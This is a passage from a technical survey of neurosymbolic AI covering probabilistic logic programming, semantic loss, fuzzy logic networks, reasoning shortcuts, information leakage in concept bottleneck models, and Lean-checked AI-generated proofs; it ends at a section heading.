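Four families of systems use such rules in different ways. The best-known member of the first is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), a programming language. It extends an existing language for probabilistic logic with neural predicates, which are statements whose probabilities come from a neural network.

DeepProbLog answers a question in four steps. In an example with fixed probabilities, a burglary (0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off a burglar alarm, and a neighbour, Mary, calls if she hears it (0.5). To find the probability that Mary calls, the system first collects the relevant facts and rules. It then rewrites them as one formula, "Mary hears the alarm, and there is a burglary or an earthquake". Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the case of both events twice, so the system next compiles the formula into a circuit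 in which addition and multiplication give the right result. Finally, it evaluates the circuit from the bottom up, giving 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 for the alarm and 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the call. An inspector can read the program, the formula and the value at every node of the circuit.

Training maximises the average of log p(y | x; K) over examples that give only the input and the right answer. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game that a player wins if either of two coins lands heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. A network reads photographs of the coins and estimates their probabilities of heads as 0.9 and 0.2. If the probability of a red ball is 0.5, the probability of winning is 0.96, and its derivative is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability, 0.05 with respect to the second's and 0.08 with respect to the ball's. Training passes the coins' derivatives back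 to the network and updates its parameters by ordinary gradient descent. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic and the network as black boxes to each other.

The rules remain in place after training, and any answer that would break them gets a probability of zero. Manhaeve and colleagues showed that editing the program has the effect a reader would expect. They trained a system to add pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums, then changed a few lines of the program so that it could add longer numbers. It generalised well to three-digit numbers, though accuracy was somewhat lower because errors in reading the digits compound. The convolutional network they used for comparison could not handle longer inputs.

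The second family uses the rules only as a penalty during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced this semantic loss. For a labelled example it is

semantic loss = −log Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies K] p(c | x)

and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a constant times the semantic loss. In the driving example, the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08, if the right answer is "stop", and −log 0.08, or about 2.5, if it is "go". The sum is the same as DeepProbLog's, but the trained network outputs its concepts and its answer side by side and no longer consults the rules. Changing "red light" to false leaves the answer as it was, because the network did not derive the answer from that output.

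The penalty doesn't guarantee that the network obeys the rules either. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid. On test examples, 7% of its outputs formed a valid path between the two points without the semantic loss, and 69.9% did with it. On a second task, predicting how people rank four kinds of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints and simple networks. Still, someone who knew the rule and assumed that the network followed it would have been wrong about three paths in ten. Checking a finished path against the rule shows only whether that path complies.

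Logic Tensor Networks, the third family, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, translate the logical connectives into arithmetic:

not a = 1 − a; a and b = ab; a or b = a + b − ab

For "red light or pedestrian" this gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as the probability. However, the result can depend on the rule's wording. "Red light, or a pedestrian without a red light" is logically equivalent, but its second part has a truth value of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the whole rule gets 0.9 + 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.902. The probabilistic formula gives 0.92 for both wordings. Badreddine and colleagues report a larger gap, where two ways of stating that everything meeting a condition has a certain property score 0.833 and 0.75 on the same three items. Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of the rule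 that an image belongs to exactly one class. One of two reasonable wordings always had a truth value of 1, so the network could learn nothing from it.

Training maximises the average truth of the rules over the examples. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that the trained system takes the most probable concepts and picks the answer that makes the rules truest. The trained system therefore still contains the rules, but it may output an answer that violates them.

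An inspector can also check how true any other formula is of the network's outputs. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes a repeated cycle in which a user queries a trained network in logic, decides what is wrong and adds a constraint for further training. One query tests whether people with the same level of risk get the same outcome whether or not they belong to a protected group. A high truth value would show that the outputs fit this formula on the examples tested, but not that the network bases its decisions on risk. The query therefore provides evidence about the network's behaviour but does not trace how it reached any one answer.

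The fourth family, abductive learning, reasons backwards from the right answer during training. It takes the extractor's most probable concepts, c̄, and looks for the closest assignment that fits both the answer and the rules:

ĉ = the c′ that minimises d(c̄, c′), provided that (c′, y) satisfies K

Here d is a distance measure that the designers choose. Training then maximises log p(ĉ | x), so the revised concepts serve as labels for the extractor. If the extractor outputs a red light where the right answer is "go", the revision removes the red light. If it outputs neither a red light nor a pedestrian where the right answer is "stop", adding either one is an equally small change, and the choice of d determines which one the extractor learns.

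The rules in abductive learning keep their true-or-false meaning and still derive every answer after training. An inspector can correct and rerun the short derivation, and can also see a record of how training revised the concepts. But the derivation starts from concept scores rounded to true or false, so it doesn't show whether a red light scored 0.51 or 0.99.

### Finding the concepts that decided an answer

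A full trace can include many concepts that made no difference to the answer. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removes these by computing an abductive explanation, a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. This method explains a finished system and is unrelated to abductive learning, which is a way of training one. In the driving example with rounded concepts, "red light" alone guarantees "stop", while "go" requires the absence of both a red light and a pedestrian.

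Their method works backwards through the system. It first finds the concepts that guarantee the answer under the rules, then explains only the parts of the input that the network used to identify those concepts. One of their tests is a puzzle based on Pac-Man, on a 25-cell grid with a player, a flag and eight ghosts. A small network classifies each cell, and a symbolic program computes the length of the shortest path from the player to the flag that avoids the ghosts. To explain why the path is not shorter, one can remove the ghosts one at a time and keep only those whose removal shortens it. On average, explanations required fewer than five of the 25 cells.

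For each of those cells, verification software then found a set of pixels that guarantees the network's classification. The complete explanations covered about 16% of the input on average. For a convolutional network trained on the same puzzle, SHAP marked 70% of the input and offered no guarantee. Both the model and the explanation method differ between these two results, so the comparison alone cannot show that the rules caused the difference.

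Paul and colleagues also applied SHAP to the neurosymbolic system as if it were a black box. The explanations were small, at under 5% of the input, but they were scattered over all 25 cells and made no sense, and each took almost 21 hours on average. When they applied SHAP only to the cells that the symbolic step had selected, it took about a second. Using the system's rules thus made it much easier to explain.

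The method requires the network to read each cell independently, and the verification software could not handle the larger convolutional networks in a reasonable time. It can prove that certain pixels guarantee the classification "ghost", but it does not show what the network recognises in them. Paul and colleagues warn that interactions between the neural and symbolic parts can make a system harder to understand than a network alone.

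### The cost of exact reasoning

The driving example has four assignments, but twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million. Computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the ways to satisfy an arbitrary logical formula, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Compiling the rules into a circuit often helps. For the rule that exactly one of n statements is true, Xu and colleagues report that compilation reduces the work from order n² steps to order n. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but Marra and colleagues note that the size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

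*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning time per training example on sums of two handwritten numbers. Two numbers of N digits each have 10^(2N) possible readings. DeepProbLog took 0.48 seconds for two-digit numbers and timed out on three-digit ones. The paper's own exact method took 0.03 seconds for two digits, 0.48 for three and 6.1 for four, and timed out at eight.

Their method saves work by evaluating whole groups of assignments at once. In the driving example, once "red light" is true the answer is "stop" whatever the pedestrian does, so the method adds 0.9 without checking the pedestrian. Only the remaining 0.1 needs splitting, into 0.02 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go". If the search ends after the first step, the method can still report that p(stop) lies between 0.9 and 1, and the width of that interval is the probability left unexamined.

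Other approximations reveal less about how the system reached its answer. Scallop, a relative of DeepProbLog, can keep only the k most probable proofs of an answer. With k = 1, the driving system would keep the proof from the red light, report 0.9 and drop the pedestrian from the trace. The error here is only 0.02, but in general it depends on the discarded proofs, and k does not limit it. A-NeSI trains neural networks to approximate the result of the reasoning. On eight-digit sums, it and Valentin and colleagues' approximate method were both roughly 70% accurate, but A-NeSI was more than 50 times faster. Because a network produces the answer by approximating the rules, a derivation from the rules no longer describes how the system reached it.

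Even exact reasoning may be too long to read. If a system adds two two-digit numbers and answers 63, the probability of that answer is a sum over 64 pairs of numbers, from 0 + 63 to 63 + 0. For four-digit numbers and the answer 9999, there are 10,000 pairs. A complete list would be faithful but of little use. An explanation that shows only the most probable pair is readable but accounts for only part of the probability.

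### The conditions for interpretability by design

These limits explain why Marra and colleagues require the symbolic reasoning to be bounded. They give no figure for how much reasoning people can follow, which presumably varies with the reader and the task. Some systems clearly meet this condition. In one of Valentin and colleagues' tests, a network judges the margin, shape and texture of a leaf, and a fixed decision tree uses these features to name one of eleven species. There are at most 120 combinations of features, and the tree often needs only one or two of the three features. Accuracy was 80.8%, so the network still made mistakes, but a botanist could see which judgement had led to each wrong name and correct it.

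Marra and colleagues' other condition, that the two parts of the system share meanings, also applies to probabilities. They point out that an ordinary network given 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events need not multiply them to get 0.14, the probability of both. A reasoning layer does multiply them, but its result is only as accurate as its inputs. If the extractor gives red lights a probability of 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time, the 0.92 for "stop" is a poor estimate even though the layer calculated it correctly.

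The trace does not show how the extractor arrived at 0.9. To find out, Marra and colleagues suggest looking for circuits in the neural part or training replacement models of it. Researchers apply the same methods to conventional networks, where they have the same weaknesses. The neural part may at least be easier to study, because its job is narrower. In the Pac-Man puzzle it only had to classify single cells, and one hidden layer of 128 units was enough, whereas the purely neural system needed four convolutional layers and three further layers of up to 4,096 units.

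Finally, the extractor may have learned to report "red light" when it sees a pedestrian. The car would still stop correctly, and every step of the derivation would follow the rules, but the trace would give the wrong reason.

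## When learned symbols do not mean what their names say

A neurosymbolic system that reaches right answers through wrong concepts has learned a reasoning shortcut. Shortcuts are the main evidence against the view that such systems are transparent by design. They arise because engineers usually train these systems on answers alone, since labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The extractor therefore gets no direct training on what a red light looks like.

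### Sixty ways to read four digits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates the problem using a system that learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A single extractor reads each image separately, so it gives a 4 the same value wherever it appears. Training rewards any reading in which the first pair adds up to 9 and the second to 5.

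Ten readings of the 4 and the 5 add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six readings of the 3 and the 2 add up to 5, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. Together, 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the training data, and only one is intended. The extractor might read the 4 as 9, the 5 as 0, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Both training answers would be right, and the trace for the first would be "9 + 0 = 9", which is correct arithmetic. But for a new pair, a 4 and a 2, the system would answer 13 instead of 6.

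Adding different sums to the training data can help, though more pictures of the same two sums would not. Suppose the data also include doubles, in which a digit d is added to itself to give 2d. The shared extractor must give both images the same value r, and r + r = 2d only if r = d, so each double fixes the reading of its digit. Two doubles are enough here, because 4 + 4 = 8 fixes the 4 and therefore the 5, and 3 + 3 = 6 fixes the 3 and therefore the 2. The argument fails if the left and right images have separate extractors, since one could read a 4 as 3 and the other as 5.

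Pairs of the same digit work because each pair has a different sum. Exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, gives "false" for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. An extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 therefore never causes a wrong answer, however many examples it is trained on.

### The general condition

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this into a general test. Let g be the true concepts in a training example, α(g) the extractor's reading of them and β the answer that the rules derive from a set of concepts. A wrong reading goes undetected if

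β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings α that meet this condition, minus one for the intended reading.

In the driving system, three of the four combinations of "red light" and "pedestrian" lead to "stop". An unrestricted extractor can map each of these to any of the three without changing the answer, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. The fourth combination, no red light and no pedestrian, is the only one that leads to "go", so it can only be mapped to itself. All 27 mappings give the correct answers, but 26 of them are shortcuts, even if the training data include every combination. In general, M combinations with the same answer multiply the count by M to the power M, so four would contribute a factor of 256.

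The condition depends on the rules, the training data and what the extractor can learn, not on how the reasoning layer handles probabilities. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, for example, give the same answers when the concepts are certain, so they share the shortcuts in which every concept is certain. Choosing a different neurosymbolic design therefore does not by itself remove these shortcuts.

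Engineers can check for shortcuts before training a system. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for them as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces them to symmetries in the rules. If no shortcut exists, each image determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the answer, then a probabilistic system that fits the data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts.

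A model can also satisfy its rules without learning any useful concept. For instance, an extractor that never detects pedestrians never breaks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this failure from learning an unintended interpretation, and describes it as a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal.

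### Pedestrians read as red lights

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car while the traffic light is green, and the extractor has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights. It gives "red light" a probability of 0.95 and "pedestrian" 0.05. The usual rule yields p(stop) = 1 − 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.95, so the car correctly stops, but the explanation incorrectly cites a red light.

That explanation faithfully describes what the reasoning layer did, but it is wrong about the street, and relying on it could cause harm. A passenger who notices the green light but not the pedestrian might try to correct the supposed mistake by setting "red light" to 0. This would lower p(stop) to 0.05, and the car would drive on.

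The same thing happens if engineers reuse the extractor under a new rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency and should stop only for pedestrians. With the same extractor outputs, the probability of stopping is 0.05, and the ambulance drives towards the pedestrian.

A formal proof can have the same weakness. A proof that the car always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true guarantees only that it stops for whatever makes the variable true, which might not be pedestrians.

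### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

A shortcut can exist without being learned. Marconato and colleagues measured how often systems learned shortcuts on two tasks, adding two digits and telling whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s. They trained the systems on every possible combination of concepts and kept 30 nearly perfect runs of each type of system. On the bits, every run had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of DeepProbLog runs had learned one, along with 82.9% of runs with a semantic loss and all runs with Logic Tensor Networks. When the extractor had to process each digit or bit separately, no run learned a shortcut.

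Processing the digits separately did not ensure correct concepts when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. They could mistake even digits for odd ones, and vice versa, and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, for example, are both 12. Marconato and colleagues scored answers and concepts by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, with 100 as a perfect score. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 for its answers and 0.1 for its concepts. With a semantic loss, the scores were 99.3 and 0.2.

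*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collected such tasks into a test suite called rsbench. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) added results on two more tasks. The table shows average F1 scores for DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules in every case but no concept labels.

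| Task | Answers | Concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, even-only and odd-only pairs | 85 | 0.1 | Marconato and colleagues |
| Choosing driving actions from real dashcam images | 71 | 39 | Marconato and colleagues |
| Choosing driving actions in simulated scenes | 80 | 49 | Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) |
| Matching patterns of shapes and colours | 87 | 25 | Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) |
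| Telling whether a sum of two digits is odd | 99 | 43 | Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) |
| Classifying scenes of several objects | 99 | 25 | Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) |

Low concept scores can also come from images that are hard to read. On the dashcam images, an extractor trained with full concept labels still reached only 60, so shortcuts account for perhaps 20 of the missing points. Image difficulty can explain less of the loss on the digit tasks, because DeepProbLog scored 99 for concepts on ordinary digit addition, which has no shortcuts when one extractor reads the digits separately.

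The countrss program in the rsbench suite counts the readings that fit a task. For the rule that three bits must all be 1, it found six when the training data were complete, one for each possible order of the bits. For the rule that an odd number of them must be 1, it found 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, that number rose to 192. Each count includes the intended reading.

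The suite also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that a system never uses. On the simulated driving scenes, DeepProbLog's collapse score was 0.86, so it solved the task with a small part of its vocabulary. A low score does not guarantee good concepts, because a system that swaps two concepts still uses both.

Bortolotti and colleagues also looked for the same concepts inside conventional networks without rules. On the simulated scenes, a conventional network scored 44 for concepts, compared with 49 for DeepProbLog and 46 for Logic Tensor Networks. The method for finding concepts in the conventional network is noisy and may understate its score. These results offer little evidence that the traffic rules gave the neurosymbolic systems much better concepts.

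The rules were then changed to let an emergency vehicle pass red lights. DeepProbLog's score for its answers fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. The ordinary network's score fell further, from 93 to 47. But the score of a network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, fell only from 90 to 81. The systems with explicit rules were therefore not the most robust to the change.

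### Systems that learn their own rules

A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts before answering, but it learns how to combine them instead of following stated rules. The last step is usually a weighted sum. With weights of 4 for "red light" and 5 for "pedestrian" and a constant of −3, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 3.6 + 1.0 − 3 = 1.6. The positive total means "stop", and a reader can see that the red light contributed most. Engineers often train these models with at least some concept labels.

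Without such labels, a system can get both the concepts and the way of combining them wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut. When the task is to tell whether a sum is odd, using only digits up to 4, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the system learns it. Their count excludes harmless alternatives, in which the system uses the right concepts under different names and combines them accordingly.

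In one experiment, the training data contained every type of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. Such a system can fit this data by reading each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but it fails on an even digit followed by an odd one, for which it gives −1.

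A concept bottleneck model trained on these data scored 99 on familiar types of pairs and 1 on the missing type. Adding concept labels for all the training data raised the score on the missing type to only 40, because the model could still combine correct digits in the wrong way. Also training the final layer on true digits and their answers raised that score to 97. Even then, the final layer scored only 69 when given true digits from the missing type.

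### Information leakage

Concept scores can have the right meaning and still carry information that their names do not suggest. Suppose a model must distinguish four equally common bird species, and only species A and B have a hooked beak. Knowing whether the beak is hooked narrows four species to two, which provides one of the two bits needed to identify the species. But a network might give "hooked beak" a score of 0.95 for species A, 0.85 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the exact score for this one concept is enough to identify the species.

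This is information leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measure it for each concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's score, c is the concept's true value, and y is the answer. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the answer. The bird example gives (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. A related measure tests whether two concept scores share more information with each other than the true concepts do.

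Leakage undermines both explanations and corrections. An explanation that lists "hooked beak" as the reason for choosing species B omits that the model used the difference between scores of 0.85 and 0.95. If an expert correctly confirms that the beak is hooked and sets the score to 1, the model may switch from B, the right answer, to A.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four types of model, using one training run of each. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.05. A variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.10, and a probabilistic one scored 0.11. The fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer directly from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence of transparency unless the answer depends on the concepts.

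A more direct test is to retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels between images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the labelled concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and another that replaces the model's concept scores with standard values. Its own model showed no sign of leakage, whereas a model built without human concept labels leaked strongly, because its final layer used the exact scores to predict the class.

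A model with hundreds of concepts could classify images well even if none of the concepts matched its name. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a network represents images as lists of d numbers that separate the classes, a set of random "concepts" will usually keep the classes separate once the number of concepts is proportional to d.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the leakage in the bird example, but the model can no longer tell A from B. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to the choice of concepts, which may not contain enough information for the task. Some designs add a bypass that lets information about the image skip the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such models to their concepts can make them substantially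 less accurate. More concepts would reduce the need for leakage, but people would have to define and label them.

### What it costs to get the right concepts

The four-digit example shows how much each remedy for shortcuts can help. The table gives the number of readings that still fit both the original two sums and the added information.

| Added information | Readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
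| Different digits must have different readings | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is greater than the second | 15 |
| The product of the two digits | 4 |
| Concept labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |

A reconstruction penalty aims for the second row. The penalty requires the system to redraw its input from the concepts, which is hard if a 4 and a 2 have the same reading. But 36 readings keep all four digits distinct, and the penalty does not distinguish among them. In Marconato and colleagues' test with even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. The method is also hard to apply to street scenes, where redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background.

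The third and fourth rows show training on several tasks at once. A second task helps only if it distinguishes the concepts that the first one confuses, and comparing the digits does this less well than multiplying them. The sum and product together still leave four readings, because swapping the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither result. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* incorrectly states that only the intended reading remains. In an experiment with other digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 after training on sums, 38 after training on products, and 99.8 after training on both. This approach requires a second set of answers for the same kind of images, and a suitable task may be hard to find outside arithmetic.

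Adding a rule can have a similar effect without new answers. If the driving rules state that a light cannot be red and green at once, an extractor that detects a green light can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light. This works only if the training images include pedestrians at green lights. Digit addition has no comparable rule to add, because its existing rule is already complete.

The most direct remedy is to train on concept labels. On the dashcam images, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 60.5 but lowered its answer score from 71 to 68. Some labels were poor, particularly those for the concepts needed to decide on a left turn. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can learn the labelled combinations and still misclassify the rest.

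*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by comparing each input with a few typical examples of each concept. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on the even and odd digits and from 25 to 94 on the patterns of shapes and colours. Of the remedies here, this one gives the best result for the labelling it requires. It depends on images of the same concept clustering in the network's internal representation, which is easier with digits than with the varied obstacles on a road. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the method does not prevent all shortcuts on the dashcam images.

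An entropy term requires far fewer resources. It rewards the system for using all its concepts about equally often, which discourages collapse but does not favour the right concepts over a reshuffled set. On the dashcam images, it raised the concept score from 39 to 48 without making the answers worse. On the even and odd digits, neither the entropy term nor labels for some of the concepts improved DeepProbLog's concept score on its own. Using both raised the score to 88, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.

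These remedies are less effective when the system also learns its rules. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) found that concept labels helped on the odd-sum task, but adding reconstruction and entropy terms did not further improve the concepts or the learned rule. Contrastive learning, which trains the extractor to give altered versions of an image the same concepts, reduced collapse but did not make the concepts more accurate.

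If shortcuts remain, a system can still indicate which concepts are doubtful. BEARS trains several extractors to find different interpretations of the concepts that all fit the answers. One might classify a pedestrian as a red light while another classifies it correctly. Averaging the two gives "red light" and "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.5 each, so the user knows not to trust either. Both extractors classify green lights the same way, so confidence in that concept stays high. People can then label the uncertain concepts first. In practice, five to ten extractors have been enough.

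Each extractor on its own leads to "stop" with certainty, but if the reasoning layer receives only the two averages and treats them as independent, it computes the probability of "stop" as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. BEARS avoids this error by averaging over whole extractors. Agreement between extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Symbols from pretrained models

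Another response is to stop training the extractor on the answers. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) proposes prompting a foundation model, a large model pretrained on general data, to name the symbols in an input. An ordinary program then reasons over them. The foundation model receives no training signal from the program, so the program cannot teach it to misread inputs in ways that still produce correct answers.

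They compared this approach with trained neurosymbolic systems on five tasks. Prompting was more accurate by 39 percentage points on questions about family relationships in short texts, and by 15 on questions about scenes of objects. The trained systems were better by 11 points at adding five digits, by 25 at evaluating handwritten formulas and by 31 at identifying leaves. Prompting was also less sensitive to slight noise in the images. With 3% noise, its accuracy on the formulas fell by 6 points, compared with 21 for the trained system. The strongest models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much more capable models have since replaced them, and the gap was already narrowing as models grew.

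Stein and colleagues then examined the cases in which the trained system answered correctly and the prompted one did not. The trained system had the correct symbols in none of these cases on the family relationships, and in only 14% on the scenes of objects. Some of its advantage in accuracy therefore came from wrong symbols that happened to produce the right answer. Because the prompted system failed in all of these cases, they do not show whether its symbols are usually right.

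Direct measurements of concepts from pretrained models are less encouraging. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tested three concept bottleneck models that get their concepts from vision-language models, which are pretrained on images and text. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, the three models scored between 54 and 57 for concepts, although one scored 96 for its answers. A model trained with 0.71% of the human concept labels scored 77 for concepts, and one trained with all of them scored 99. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes that most work on such models doesn't focus on the quality of their concepts at all.

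These bottleneck models scored low, but they use pretrained models differently from how Stein and colleagues do, so prompting a current model might still give better results. Pretraining plausibly teaches many common concepts well, since matching millions of images to captions requires telling colours and shapes apart. A car maker could test this for "red light" and "pedestrian" with a modest set of labelled images, without labelling the whole training set.

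Some concepts, such as a leaf's margin, shape and texture, are harder to check. Stein and colleagues asked people to judge the trained system's readings of leaves whose species it had named correctly and the prompted system had not. The raters judged 59% of its margin readings and 60% of its shape readings to be wrong. On texture, they agreed barely more often than chance, so a photograph may not show enough to determine the correct texture.

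## Proof checkers, solvers and runtime guards around neural models

In the most widely used neurosymbolic systems today, a general-purpose language model writes a program, a proof or a proposed action, and ordinary software runs or checks it. These systems have no concept extractor trained alongside the rules. Marra and colleagues describe such tools as already central to the leading models, which use solvers and proof checkers when answering questions and learn from the results during training. As with Logic-LM, people can inspect what the model passes to the tool, but not how the model produced it.

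### A model reads the symbols and a program computes the answer

In tests by Stein and colleagues, a prompted Gemini model read one handwritten formula as 1 − 7/9 instead of 1 − 1/9. A program that evaluates such formulas would then return 2/9 instead of 8/9. A reader who compares the picture with the model's list of symbols can see that one digit is in question and that the arithmetic is correct. If the model had answered only "2/9", the reader could not have told a misread digit from a subtraction mistake. The list doesn't show why the model read the 1 as a 7, though Stein and colleagues count this picture among those that are hard to read.

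The error can also be in the program. On one question about family relationships, the prompted model extracted the right facts, but the program could not derive an answer from them. A trained neurosymbolic system got the right answer from a made-up fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. An engineer can find such a gap in the program by reading it and fix it without changing the model.

In other systems the language model also writes the input to the reasoning software. SatLM, which Stein and colleagues cite, translates a problem into constraints for a solver, much as Logic-LM does. This translation can be wrong. Suppose a puzzle says that Anna and Ben sit next to each other in a row of five chairs, and the model writes A = B + 1, which puts Anna on Ben's right. The solver will apply that constraint correctly but exclude four of the eight possible placements. A reader can spot this mistake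 when there is only one line of constraints but might miss it among a thousand.

Solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, so nobody can follow their search either. This matters less when the solver finds a solution, because anyone can check the values against the constraints. If the solver reports that no solution exists, the reader needs a proof, and probably a program to check it.

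### A model writes a proof and Lean checks it

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and proofs. Its reliability depends on what its chief architect calls a small trusted kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). Someone writes the theorem's statement as code, and a neural model writes a proof, also as code. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who or what wrote it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean in this way to check the proofs its neural network proposes.

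A result from November 23, 2026 shows how far this can go. Take a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparably fast sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Complexity theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP, and it is an algebraic counterpart of the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that by Anthropic's proof the permanent needs at least

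2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant. A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any fixed k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, which is slightly weaker but also beats every polynomial.

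*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. No human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out, and Lean's check did not require anyone to trace a circuit in Claude or read its activations. Whether the theorem is true does not depend on why neural networks are as powerful as they are, and Fortnow remarks in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we have no real idea why.

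Verified proofs vary in how readable they are. Fortnow could summarise Anthropic's argument, which splits into two cases and settles one by a rank argument and the other by diagonalization. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, was much harder to read. It came out on October 6 with a Lean certificate, among hundreds of other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, could not read the paper without an AI's help. Aaronson reported in a later post, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, that after a few weeks of study with colleagues she was giving lectures on it. She had come to understand the proof but had learned nothing about the network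 that wrote it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude's help is an extreme case, at 17 million lines of Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it came without an explanatory paper, and that Alpöge estimated a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Every step can be traced, but nobody can take in the whole proof. Lipton's complaint about long rule lists applies here on a much larger scale. Similarly, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and even simplified a human proof, by the mathematician Peter Scholze, without fully understanding it, according to a presentation on the Lean (2026) website.

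### The formal statement and the intended one

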